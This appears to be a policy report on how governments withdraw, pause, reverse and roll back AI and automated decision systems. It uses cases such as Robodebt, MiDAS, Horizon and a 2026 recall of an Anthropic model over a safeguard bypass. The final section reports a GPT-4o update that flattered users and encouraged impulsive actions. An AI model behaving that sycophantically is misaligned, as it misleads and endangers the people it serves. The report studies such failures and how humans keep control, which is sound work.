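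Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, DW reported. These included government agencies as well as companies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The Commerce Department didn't say how many organisations qualified or how it chose them, GovConWire noted. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft were promised only that it would return "as quickly as possible".

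If the invented benefits agency had used Fable 5 and had no substitute, it would have lost 11 working days, allowing for the federal holiday on 19 June:

11 × 2,400 = 26,400 claims added to the backlog.

The restored Fable 5 also behaved differently. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but stopped harmless requests more often during routine programming. Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests instead. An agency that used Fable 5 to write software would have had good reason to repeat its tests before resuming, because some answers now came from a different model.

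People disagree about whether the order was justified. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including its rivals', could identify the same vulnerabilities, and argued that recalling a model over such a narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn replied that a company that calls its product a munition shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the policy as volatile. The published evidence favours Anthropic's view of how large the danger was, though the government may have had to decide before anyone had run those comparisons. Agencies have to plan for such orders either way,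 because a mistaken order interrupts their service as much as a justified one.

### NSPM-11 and supplier off switches

On 5 June 2026, a week before the shutdown, President Trump signed a directive to prevent suppliers from switching off military AI on their own initiative. The directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security systems to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. It doesn't protect a benefits agency, because it applies only to bodies with national security systems.

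Lawyers could read this in two ways. If the approval clause applies only to modifications, a supplier may not have the ability to disable a system at all. If it applies to the whole list, a supplier may disable a system once the government agrees. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports the second reading, because it describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

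A contract can forbid a supplier to switch off a model, but the supplier's engineers can still do so while the model runs on the supplier's servers. To remove that ability, the government would have to run the model on servers it controls and install the supplier's updates itself.

The directive relies heavily on penalties. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against its policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to one year. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that she was "waiting to see what that looks like in a clause". In the same article, a former CIA technology chief similarly said that the result depends on the contract each official writes. New General Services Administration rules for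 purchasing AI took effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

Former officials told Breaking Defense that the directive plainly grew out of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, in which the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The argument for the ban on off switches has four steps:

1. Soldiers and intelligence staff depend on some AI systems so heavily that losing one without warning could cost lives.
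2. A supplier with an off switch might use it because of a mistake, a business dispute or a moral objection, and an attacker who broke into the supplier might use it too.
3. The decision to stop such a system belongs to officials who answer to the elected government.
4. Punishing the supplier afterwards would come too late to undo the harm.

Therefore no supplier should be able to stop such a system without the government's approval.

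The first step is true of some systems but clearly not all. A military office that loses its email summaries overnight, for example, can wait until morning. The directive covers systems that personnel "depend on for their missions". That could include almost any system, so a contract would need to list the ones covered.

The evidence for the second step is weaker than the dispute might suggest. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, on lethal autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance within the United States. The disagreement was about permitted uses, and no public account describes the company shutting off a model mid-operation. Still, events in June 2026 showed that a supplier can disable a model for everyone within hours, and an attacker with the same access might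 do the same.

Most people would accept the third step, but it lets one part of the government order a shutdown that harms another, and the directive doesn't deal with this. NSA staff lost access to Mythos 5 because of a Commerce Department order, and a ban on suppliers acting without federal approval would not have helped them.

The fourth step's reasoning is right about sudden failures, but it also applies to dangerous faults. If a supplier discovers one and has to wait for approval to act, punishing someone later won't undo the resulting harm either. The ban on unapproved modifications makes this worse because it may cover safety fixes. After the June shutdown, Anthropic promised to begin deploying safeguards as soon as it confirmed a bypass of the most severe kind, but for a national security customer it might have to ask permission first.

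### A dangerous fault at night

Suppose a military logistics office uses a hosted model to turn requests for medical supplies into flight schedules. At 1 a.m. the supplier's engineers find that the latest version sends one shipment in 25 to the wrong base. They call the office, but nobody answers until 7 a.m.

If an evacuation is under way, the office receives 50 requests an hour. Leaving the model on for those six hours misdirects

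50 × 6 ÷ 25 = 12 shipments.

Without the model, staff can schedule only 10 requests an hour by hand, so stopping it would leave

(50 − 10) × 6 = 240 requests waiting.

On a quiet night the office gets 8 requests an hour. The fault would misdirect about two shipments, and staff could handle every request by hand, so stopping the model would cause no delays.

The model should stay on during the evacuation unless one misdirected shipment does as much harm as 20 delayed ones. It should be switched off on the quiet night. But the supplier doesn't know which kind of night it is, and the office doesn't know about the fault. If the supplier is strictly banned from stopping the model, the model will run on both nights, while a supplier free to use its own judgement would probably stop it on both.

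Supporters of the ban can reply that the real failure was the unanswered telephone. A military office that depends on a model should have someone on duty who can stop it. Nguyen, a former NSA official, says the directive's standard requires a system to be "severable the moment it goes wrong", and on that view the government should control the shutoff and have someone available to use it at all hours. This is a good answer where the government does keep someone on duty. But the directive defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and an office that can't be reached for six hours lacks that ability.

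Critics of the ban can point out that the supplier will often be the first to know about a fault, because it sees the same model working for many customers and has the engineers who understand it. Some faults are also much worse than a misdirected shipment. If the model were sending classified files to an outsider, waiting until 7 a.m. could be disastrous even during an evacuation.

### An emergency pause agreed in advance

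The government could approve certain pauses before anyone needs them. NSPM-11 requires knowledge and approval, but it doesn't say that an official must give the approval on the night. The contract could allow the supplier to pause a model under conditions such as these:

- The supplier has found one of the faults listed in the contract, and two of its employees have confirmed it.
- The pause affects only the faulty version, and the system returns to the previous version if that one is safe.
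- The supplier alerts several named officials at once, and any of them can end the pause.
- The pause expires after six hours unless the agency extends it.
- The agency can block pauses in advance for a limited period, for example during an evacuation.

The last condition deals with the problem in the example. Before the evacuation, the office would switch on the block, so the model would keep running while the supplier tried to reach someone. On the quiet night there would be no block, so the supplier could stop the model at 1 a.m. For a few faults, such as leaking classified files, the contract could let a pause override the block.

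This arrangement might still violate the directive on its stricter reading, which bars a supplier from having any ability to disable a system. The agency could avoid that by keeping the switch in its own gateway. The supplier would send a signed warning, and government-controlled software would pause the model under the agency's rules.

A pause also creates risks. A supplier could report an invented fault to stop a use it objects to, and an attacker who has broken into the supplier could send a false warning. The time limit and the right to end the pause keep the damage small if someone at the agency is awake to use that right. Otherwise, a false warning could leave the office without service for six hours. The agency might also leave its block on permanently for convenience, so the block should expire too.

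For drafting, searching and analysis, a six-hour interruption is usually tolerable, and letting the supplier pause the model in an emergency is safer than banning it from ever doing so. Where losing the model for a few minutes could kill someone, the government has a strong case for reserving the power to switch it off. The government then needs staff who can do so at any hour, and it has to give the supplier a phone number that they will answer.

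## Failed government systems: why they kept running and how their decisions were undone

Officials can leave a harmful system running for years even when they have clear authority to stop it. Three of the best-documented examples are Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS system and the UK Post Office's Horizon software. Inquiries and courts have examined how the organisations reacted to signs of harm and what it took to put the results right. The cases offer little evidence about how AI models fail, because none of the systems was a modern AI model. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, MiDAS matched data by fixed rules, and Horizon was accounting software.

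### Robodebt

Robodebt was an attempt to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, the Department of Human Services developed the idea, and in 2015 the government adopted it as a budget measure and started the scheme.

The fault was in a method called income averaging. The scheme took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. This goes wrong for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses their job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. They truthfully report no income. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the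 benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real test), the scheme calculates a debt of

13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850,

although the person owes nothing. It was then up to them to prove it. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, a study of cancelled government systems, criticise both Robodebt and MiDAS for shifting the burden of proof in this way.

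The first credible warning about Robodebt came in December 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers in the social services department advised that the law didn't allow the government to calculate debts from averaged income alone. In March 2017, a tribunal member reached the same conclusion about a debt the scheme had raised. The department didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The government stopped raising debts this way in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

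The responsible ministers or the heads of the two departments could have ended the scheme at any time, but the government would have had to give up savings it had already announced. The New Daily (2023) reports that the inquiry heard evidence that officials ignored advice about the scheme's legality. Outside scrutiny also failed, partly because officials obstructed it. Australia's corruption watchdog later found that a deputy secretary had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation, according to the Canberra Daily.

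The New Daily reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, and values the 2020 settlement at A$1.2 billion. The A$1.2 billion includes debts that the government agreed to stop pursuing, as well as repayments and interest, which The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal* puts at A$751 million and A$112 million. In September 2025, almost six years after the practice ended, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In total, it has promised nearly A$590 million more in cash than it wrongly collected.

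### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) in 2013. When a claimant's information conflicted with an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If it received no satisfactory answer, it could declare fraud and impose a penalty. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged nobody had checked the system's conclusions.

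The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes what happened to one claimant. On 3 December 2014 the agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested in time, but on 16 June 2015 the agency seized his tax refund anyway. According to the court's docket, he sued on 9 September. Three weeks later, 301 days after the accusation, the agency declared its own findings "null and void" after reviewing the information he had submitted. It subsequently returned his money.

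Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, says the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015 and gives its error rate as 93%, a figure that comes from a review of cases the computer decided alone. The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more cases, in which staff had played some part, and by May 2017 it was reversing 47.5% of them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff involvement appears to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

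The head of the agency could have required human checks from the start, but the agency had financial reasons not to look for errors. It had borrowed heavily from the federal government during the recession, and Carr notes that the state's auditor had criticised it for missing overpayments and failing to collect penalties. After MiDAS arrived, the agency collected much more in penalties. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the fund holding them grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

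Redden and colleagues attribute the end of automated fraud findings to pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit, which claimants filed in April 2015. That autumn the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17 (2016). A 2017 state law required humans to make the decisions. The rest of MiDAS was still handling claims during the pandemic, and in December 2023 the agency was still planning to replace it, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023). Withdrawing only the automated fraud findings stopped the automatic accusations without interrupting benefit payments.

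Bauserman's lawsuit became a class action, and a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). That was more than eight years after he sued. Only about 3,000 people shared the money, an average of under $7,000 each before legal fees. The number was that small mainly because a 2019 ruling limited the case to people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, according to Legal News. Carr says the state had separately reimbursed people for lost benefits, but many spent that money on the legal costs of their appeals.

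### Horizon

The Post Office introduced Horizon in 1999 to keep its branches' accounts. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, had to make good any shortfall. Bugs made Horizon show shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office treated them as evidence of theft or false accounting. It brought most of the resulting prosecutions itself, and its executives could have stopped those without asking anyone.

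In early 2004, an independent computer expert in a dispute between the Post Office and a Lancashire subpostmistress concluded that the Horizon system in her branch was defective. The Post Office settled with her and continued prosecuting others. Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) quotes the chair of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, as finding that senior people knew of bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". This was easier because English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The records that might have provided that evidence belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.

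The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of subpostmasters wrongly prosecuted at about 1,000. Costa Calida Radio's *Inquiry Finds ‘Unacceptable Conduct’ Behind Post Office Horizon Scandal* dates the prosecutions to 2000–2013 and says about 10,000 people may be entitled to redress. The inquiry found the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides.

In December 2019, a High Court judge found that the early versions of Horizon had serious defects, which ended the main dispute over its reliability. By June 2025 the government had paid about £1 billion to more than 7,000 people. The following month, Williams was still recommending that the government and the Post Office agree on what "full and fair" compensation meant, according to NEN's *Post Office Scandal* (2025). Branches were still using a later version of Horizon then, but as in Michigan, the important change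 was that the Post Office had stopped using the system's output to accuse people.

### Reasons for the delays

| System | First credible warning | Harmful use stopped | Months between | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | December 2014, internal legal advice | November 2019 | 59 | Ministers, heads of two departments |
| MiDAS | April 2015, federal lawsuit | Autumn 2015 | About 6 | Head of the agency, state governor |
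| Horizon | Early 2004, independent expert | 2013 | About 110 | Post Office executives, the government as owner |

These intervals depend on what counts as a credible warning. The MiDAS interval looks short only because the table measures it from the lawsuit, which came about a year and a half after the system began generating accusations. Bauserman had protested four months before the lawsuit, and if the agency had counted protests like his, it could have recognised the pattern sooner.

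In all three cases, the people who could have stopped the system stood to lose something by doing so. For Robodebt that was the promised savings, for MiDAS the income from penalties, and for Horizon the convictions the Post Office had already won. This could easily happen with AI models too. For instance, the invented benefits agency has cut its staffing to fit its model, so if its managers withdrew the model, they would have to admit that the staffing plan had failed. The agency could reduce this problem by having someone outside the claims department count successful appeals and report them to the deputy head.

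The organisations also handled complaints one at a time. A claimant who won an appeal got their money back, but the system kept making the same mistake with others. An agency that uses AI can just as easily handle complaints this way.

Other lessons apply less well to AI models. Robodebt applied the same formula to everyone, so a ruling against one averaged debt cast doubt on all of them. An AI model may handle one claim wrongly and a nearly identical one correctly. A single successful appeal therefore proves less about the other cases, and a court or auditor would need to examine a sample of them.

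### Two studies of how systems come to an end

Redden and colleagues looked for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the UK and the US. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They found 61 systems. They then studied 12 of them in more depth, covering fraud detection, child welfare and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

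About half of the systems, 31, had been in full use. Governments dropped another 12 during development or after a trial. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, most of them on facial recognition. The 31 are the most relevant here, because a ban on something an agency has never used provides little evidence about how to withdraw something it depends on.

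Most decisions had several causes, and the researchers counted each one:

| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
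| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

"Legal action" includes lawsuits and nine city council decisions to ban a technology. Of the 31 systems that had been in use, 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge, and 17 had received critical media coverage. Owners often seem to need outside pressure before they stop a system that is already running.

The German state of Baden-Württemberg handled this better. It tested a burglary prediction system for four years, involved a data protection officer from the start, and commissioned an independent evaluation, then decided not to continue. Stopping is much easier when a government agrees to an outside evaluation before anyone's reputation depends on the result.

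Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to end a government's or company's use of an algorithm. They collected cases from research papers, three databases of AI incidents and conversations with experts, and reconstructed a timeline for each. In 24 cases the owner had abandoned the algorithm in at least one place, and in the other 16 it was still in use.

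The timelines tend to include six phases. Someone discovers the algorithm or its harm, critics gather evidence, they publicize it, they argue with the owner, the owner or a higher authority decides, and the algorithm is shut down. The phases can overlap or repeat. Owners had abandoned most of the 24 by choice, sometimes quickly. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a tool for screening reports of child abuse two weeks after an Associated Press story, although a pilot had been running for four years. Cases that ended through courts or regulators took much longer, typically several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people receiving home care spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

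The study also found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms that other work depended on. When courts struck down systems for assessing people's care needs, officials had to rush to build a new process and train human assessors. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise owners to plan and budget for working without the algorithm. Their evidence for this is stronger than for most of their other advice, because it is clear why an agency can't easily stop a system when it has no other way to assess people's needs.

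Neither study can show how often agencies stop harmful systems, or which pressures work best. Redden and colleagues studied 61 systems, all of which governments had stopped. Critical media investigations played a part in 24 of them, or 39%. If the press had also investigated 39% of the systems that are still running, its coverage might have made no difference. Johnson and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including 16 algorithms still in use, but they chose cases with plenty of public documentation. Both studies omit systems that harm people without attracting attention.

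Quiet withdrawals are probably missing too. The US inventory for 2025 lists roughly 325 retired AI uses, five times as many as Redden and colleagues found in all the countries they searched. Agencies probably dropped most of these for ordinary reasons such as cost, a failed trial or a better product. Stopping a system may therefore be far more routine than it seems from the famous scandals, at least when nobody has to admit to harming anyone.

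### Reversing past decisions

Withdrawing a model stops it from influencing new decisions, while reversal corrects the decisions it has already influenced and their consequences. An agency can discontinue a model, as M-25-21 requires for noncompliant high-impact uses, and still leave every earlier decision in place.

Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned an algorithm after using it never reconsidered its past decisions. As far as they could tell, employers didn't look again at rejected applications, and child welfare departments didn't reopen closed investigations. Compensation was also rare. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care its algorithm had severely cut, but hundreds of others in the same position received nothing.

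An agency has three main ways to reverse decisions. It can wait for people to appeal, review every affected case itself, or cancel a whole group of decisions at once. Waiting for appeals is cheapest for the agency, but it doesn't help people who don't know about the error or can't afford to fight it. Teddy Broe, another claimant in the Michigan case, missed his chance to protest because he hadn't received the agency's messages. By the time he wrote to the agency, he owed more than $8,000.

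Cancelling decisions in bulk is the fastest way to undo them. In May 2024 the UK Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of Horizon convictions without examining each one. The government accepted that this might clear some people who had stolen money. By the time the law passed, many subpostmasters had waited over a decade, and some had died.

Suppose an agency has issued thousands of fraud findings and a share q of them are wrong. Cancelling a correct finding loses the agency $3,000. Reviewing a case costs $100, and a wrong finding that stays in force during the review does another $1,000 of harm. The average cost per case is then

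cancelling everything: $3,000 × (1 − q)
reviewing each case: $100 + $1,000 × q.

Cancelling everything is cheaper than reviewing cases when the error rate, q, is above 72.5%. At the 93% rate in the first group of MiDAS cases, cancelling costs $210 a case and reviewing costs $1,030. At the later rate of 47.5%, cancelling costs $1,575 a case and reviewing costs $575.

The agency can do better by suspending collection for everyone on the first day and then reviewing the cases. If the suspension prevents the extra $1,000 of harm, reviews cost only $100 a case and are the better choice even at 93%. The suspension has to take effect everywhere, so the agency must also cancel any instructions it has already given to debt collectors, or to the tax authority to withhold refunds.

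These methods cannot undo all of the harm. People whom MiDAS accused lost homes and went bankrupt, and Carr reports that some still fail credit checks. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used an algorithm to help select families for fraud checks. *AI Debris* (2026), which examines the harm that failed systems leave behind, reports that youth services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. The Dutch government paid wrongly accused families €30,000 each, but the money could not restore the time children had lost at home.

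### The withdrawn exam algorithm

In 2020 the British exam boards reversed an algorithm's decisions within a week, but some of its influence remained. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) investigated what happened in Bangladesh, where many students take British A-level exams. They interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, most of them twice.

The pandemic had forced the boards to cancel the exams, so they asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject, with no ties. An algorithm then adjusted the estimated grades using the ranking and the school's past results. The boards published the adjusted grades on 11 August, and students around the world protested. On 17 August, Cambridge International, one of the boards, withdrew the adjustments and promised that nobody would receive a grade below their teacher's estimate.

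The reversal could happen this quickly because the board had kept the teachers' estimates and could restore them without assessing anyone again. An agency can prepare for a similar reversal by having caseworkers record their own view of some claims before they see the model's draft. This takes time, so it may be practical only for a sample or for the most serious decisions.

But the algorithm had influenced the estimates. It required rankings without ties, and all the teachers said they would have graded differently without that requirement. Nobody asked them to grade again. Ehsan and colleagues call such lasting effects an "algorithmic imprint".

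The interviews don't measure how large the effect was. The researchers explained the idea of an imprint before asking participants to reflect on it, which may have encouraged them to see one. None of the 33 students ended up with a lower grade than the algorithm had given. The mechanism is still convincing because people had shaped their own judgements to suit the algorithm's requirements, and that doesn't depend on how the participants felt.

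The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. Its caseworkers might learn from the model's drafts to treat a gap in someone's work history as suspicious, and keep refusing claims for that reason after the model is withdrawn. *AI Debris* warns that a withdrawn system's categories and thresholds can survive as informal "best practices". The agency's files might also contain summaries the model wrote, which caseworkers will consult when the same people claim again. Reversal should therefore include marking those summaries as unreliable and checking a sample of the decisions staff make after the withdrawal.

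### The records that reversal needs

In the earlier example, the benefits agency's fault lasted 80.5 working days and caused 6,440 wrong decisions. They are hidden among

80.5 × 4,000 = 322,000 decisions.

If all 200 caseworkers stopped taking new claims and rechecked these by hand at their usual 1,600 a day, they would need 201 working days. If the records showed that the fault affected only one type of claim, which makes up a tenth of the total, they would have 32,200 decisions to recheck and could finish in about 20 days. If the agency didn't know when the fault began and had to go back a year, or 250 working days, it would have a million decisions to check, which would take 625 working days.

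For each decision, the agency should therefore be able to find the following:

| Record | What it helps the agency work out |
|---|---|
| Model version, with the prompt and settings | Whether the faulty version handled this case |
| Inputs, including any documents the search step retrieved | What the right decision would have been |
| The model's output | Whether the fault appeared in this case |
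| Human action | Whether a caseworker accepted, edited or rejected the draft |
| Dates of the decision and of any later payment or seizure | Whether the fault was present, and whether the person can still claim |
| Where the agency sent the result | Which debt collectors, courts or other agencies need a correction |

The last record isn't on the usual list, but the MiDAS case suggests why it matters. The agency's errors had affected tax refunds, wages and credit histories, and overturning the fraud finding didn't automatically repair that damage. The case also shows why agencies need more than the date of the decision, because a claimant's eligibility for the class action depended on the day the state first took their money.

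An agency that uses a fixed formula like Robodebt's can repeat a calculation and get the same answer if it has kept the inputs. A language model may give a different answer to the same question, and its supplier may have retired the version that produced the original. An agency using a language model therefore has to save each output when the model produces it.

Missing records hurt people trying to clear their names. Lawyers for the accused in Michigan discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the system's fraud findings, according to Carr. Where an agency has already taken the money, the claimant has to start the case and pay for it, even if the agency has no evidence for its accusation.

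Agencies also need to keep records for as long as scandals take to emerge. If the Australian government had kept Robodebt's records for only 12 months, as GOV.UK Chat's team does with its questions and answers, it would have lost more than three quarters of them by the time it stopped the scheme. Twelve months may be reasonable for general questions about government services, but agencies should keep records of decisions about benefits, debts or criminal cases at least until the last deadline for an appeal or lawsuit has passed.

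### When evidence should be kept and a system deleted

An agency that withdraws a faulty system may have good reasons to delete it. The system might contain personal data that the agency had no right to use, and a new manager who finds it on a server might switch it back on. A regulator may also demand deletion. Johnson and colleagues mention that the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and ordered the company to delete the photographs it had collected and the algorithms it had built from them.

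Deleting a system and its data can destroy evidence that victims need. A shopper whom Rite Aid's staff wrongly accused of theft might want to show that the system had matched their face to someone else's photograph. This would be much harder to prove without the photograph and the system.

The law can also forbid deletion. In the United States, an organisation that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, even long before anyone sues, and federal agencies must keep official records for set periods. Once the benefits agency knows that its model has been refusing valid claims, it should expect lawsuits, so an engineer who then wipes the model's logs to protect claimants' privacy could be breaking the law.

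European data protection law offers a way to satisfy both demands. People can normally require an organisation to erase data it has used unlawfully, unless the data is needed for legal claims. They can also ask the organisation to keep the data but stop using it for anything else.

Agencies elsewhere can follow the same principle by separating the evidence from the working system. When the benefits agency withdraws its model, it could take these steps:

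- Remove the system's access to live claims, so that nobody can use it to make new decisions.
- Copy the case records, prompts, settings and test results to a sealed archive that the claims department can't open.
- Remove the model's conclusions from the files that caseworkers use every day.
- Give claimants and their lawyers a way to obtain their own records.
- Set a date for deleting the archive, after the last claim has ended or its deadline has passed.

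The third step prevents a preserved error from causing new harm. An archive may need to record that a model labelled someone a fraudster, but the caseworker who handles that person's next claim shouldn't see the label.

The archive will be incomplete if the model ran on a supplier's servers, because the agency never had a copy of the model. The agency can ask the supplier to preserve the version it used, but the supplier may refuse unless the contract requires it. If the supplier refuses, the outputs the agency saved at the time may be the only direct evidence of what the model did.

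## Rollback: returning to an earlier version

When a model update causes a fault, going back to the previous version is often the least disruptive way to restore the service. Caseworkers know how that version behaves, and the agency has already tested and approved it. But the agency has to prepare for a rollback before it upgrades, because the old version, or something it depends on, may be gone afterwards.

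### Releasing a new version in stages

The first step is to pin the model version. Suppliers often offer a name that always points to their newest model. Google moved the name "gemini-flash-latest" to a different model in January 2026 and again in May, according to its release notes. Any application using that name changed models twice in four months, whether or not its owner had tested the new ones.

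Microsoft lets customers choose when a pinned model upgrades: as soon as there is a new default version, only when the current version retires, or never, in which case the application stops working on the retirement date. For benefit decisions, the last option is the safest, provided someone is watching the date, because staff would notice if the application stopped, but an automatic upgrade could let an untested model process people's claims without anyone noticing.

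The invented benefits agency, which handles 4,000 claims a day, could release a new version like this:

1. Send a random 1% of claims, or 40 a day, to the new version, and the rest to the old one.
2. Recheck all 40, looking for blank letters, crashes and other gross faults.
3. Raise the share to 10%, recheck 100 of those 400 claims a day for five working days, and compare the error rate with the old version's.
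4. If the rate hasn't risen, move to half of all claims and then to all of them.
5. For several weeks afterwards, keep the old version ready to take all 4,000 claims.

The five days come from the earlier calculation, in which reviewers needed about that long to tell an 8% error rate from the usual 5%. The 1% stage is too small for this, since 40 claims would contain about two errors normally and three with the fault. During the five days at 10%, the fault would cause

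400 × 0.03 × 5 = 60 extra wrong decisions,

compared with 600 if the agency had moved every claim at once.

Microsoft offers customers with reserved capacity two ways to change models. Microsoft can move their traffic within 20 to 30 minutes, or customers can set up the new model beside the old one, test it and switch over themselves. The second method is better for rollback because the old model keeps running until the customer deletes it. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models, customers who don't use a model for 15 days may lose access to it if it is approaching retirement, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Sending the old version a few claims each day prevents this and confirms that it still works.

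### What has to go back together

A model's answers depend on several components that staff may have changed during the upgrade.

| Component | What can happen if staff restore only the model |
|---|---|
| Request settings | The old model runs with settings meant for the new one |
| Instructions | Wording written for the new version confuses the old one |
| Fine-tuning (extra training on the agency's own examples) | The old model runs without that training |
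| Search index | The search step retrieves the wrong documents |
| Tool settings | An agent calls tools by names that no longer exist |
| Stored memory | The old model reads notes that the faulty one wrote |

Suppliers' changes can make an earlier version's prompts, settings and tools harder to restore. OpenAI scheduled its store of reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers need to keep their instructions in their own software. Newer Claude models reject temperature, a setting that controls how much answers vary, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. An agency that removed the setting when it upgraded would have to put it back for the old model. In September 2026 Google renamed most of the built-in tools in one of its agents (for example, "write_file" became "write_to_file") and scheduled the old version to shut down 18 days later.

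Mistakes with the search index are harder to spot. To build the index, an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. The same model turns each question into a vector, and the search retrieves the passages whose vectors are most similar to it. Vectors from different embedding models usually can't be compared. Customers moving from Google's first Gemini embedding model to its second must convert all their stored text again, according to the blog gaga.art. Both models produce vectors of 3,072 numbers by default, according to Google's *Embeddings*, so search software might not report an error if vectors from the two models were mixed.

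Suppose the benefits agency upgrades its language model and its embedding model on the same day and rebuilds its index. Caseworkers then find that the new language model misstates appeal deadlines. Technicians reinstall the previous release of the application, which restores both old models, but they forget to restore the old index, which is in a separate database.

A caseworker now needs the deadline for an appeal. With vectors shortened to two numbers, say the old embedding model turns the question into (0.96, 0.28). To measure similarity, the software multiplies the first numbers together, multiplies the second numbers together and adds the results:

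| Passage | Old index | Similarity | New index | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal deadlines | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.94 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.54 |
| Office opening hours | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.54 | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.94 |

With the new index, the search retrieves the opening hours instead of the passage on deadlines that the old index would have returned, so the model has to write the letter without the rule it needs. Managers might easily conclude that the old model was faulty too.

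Keeping the old index would have prevented this at little cost. For an index as large as GOV.UK Chat's, with 700,000 pieces of text and four bytes per number, the vectors take up

700,000 × 3,072 × 4 bytes = 8.6 gigabytes,

which fits on an ordinary phone. Rebuilding the index at 20 pieces a second would take almost ten hours. Staff do have to add new and changed pages to both indexes, or the old one will soon contain outdated rules.

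### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable. The faulty version was in use for about five days, and it took OpenAI roughly three days to recognise the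 problem.

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update.

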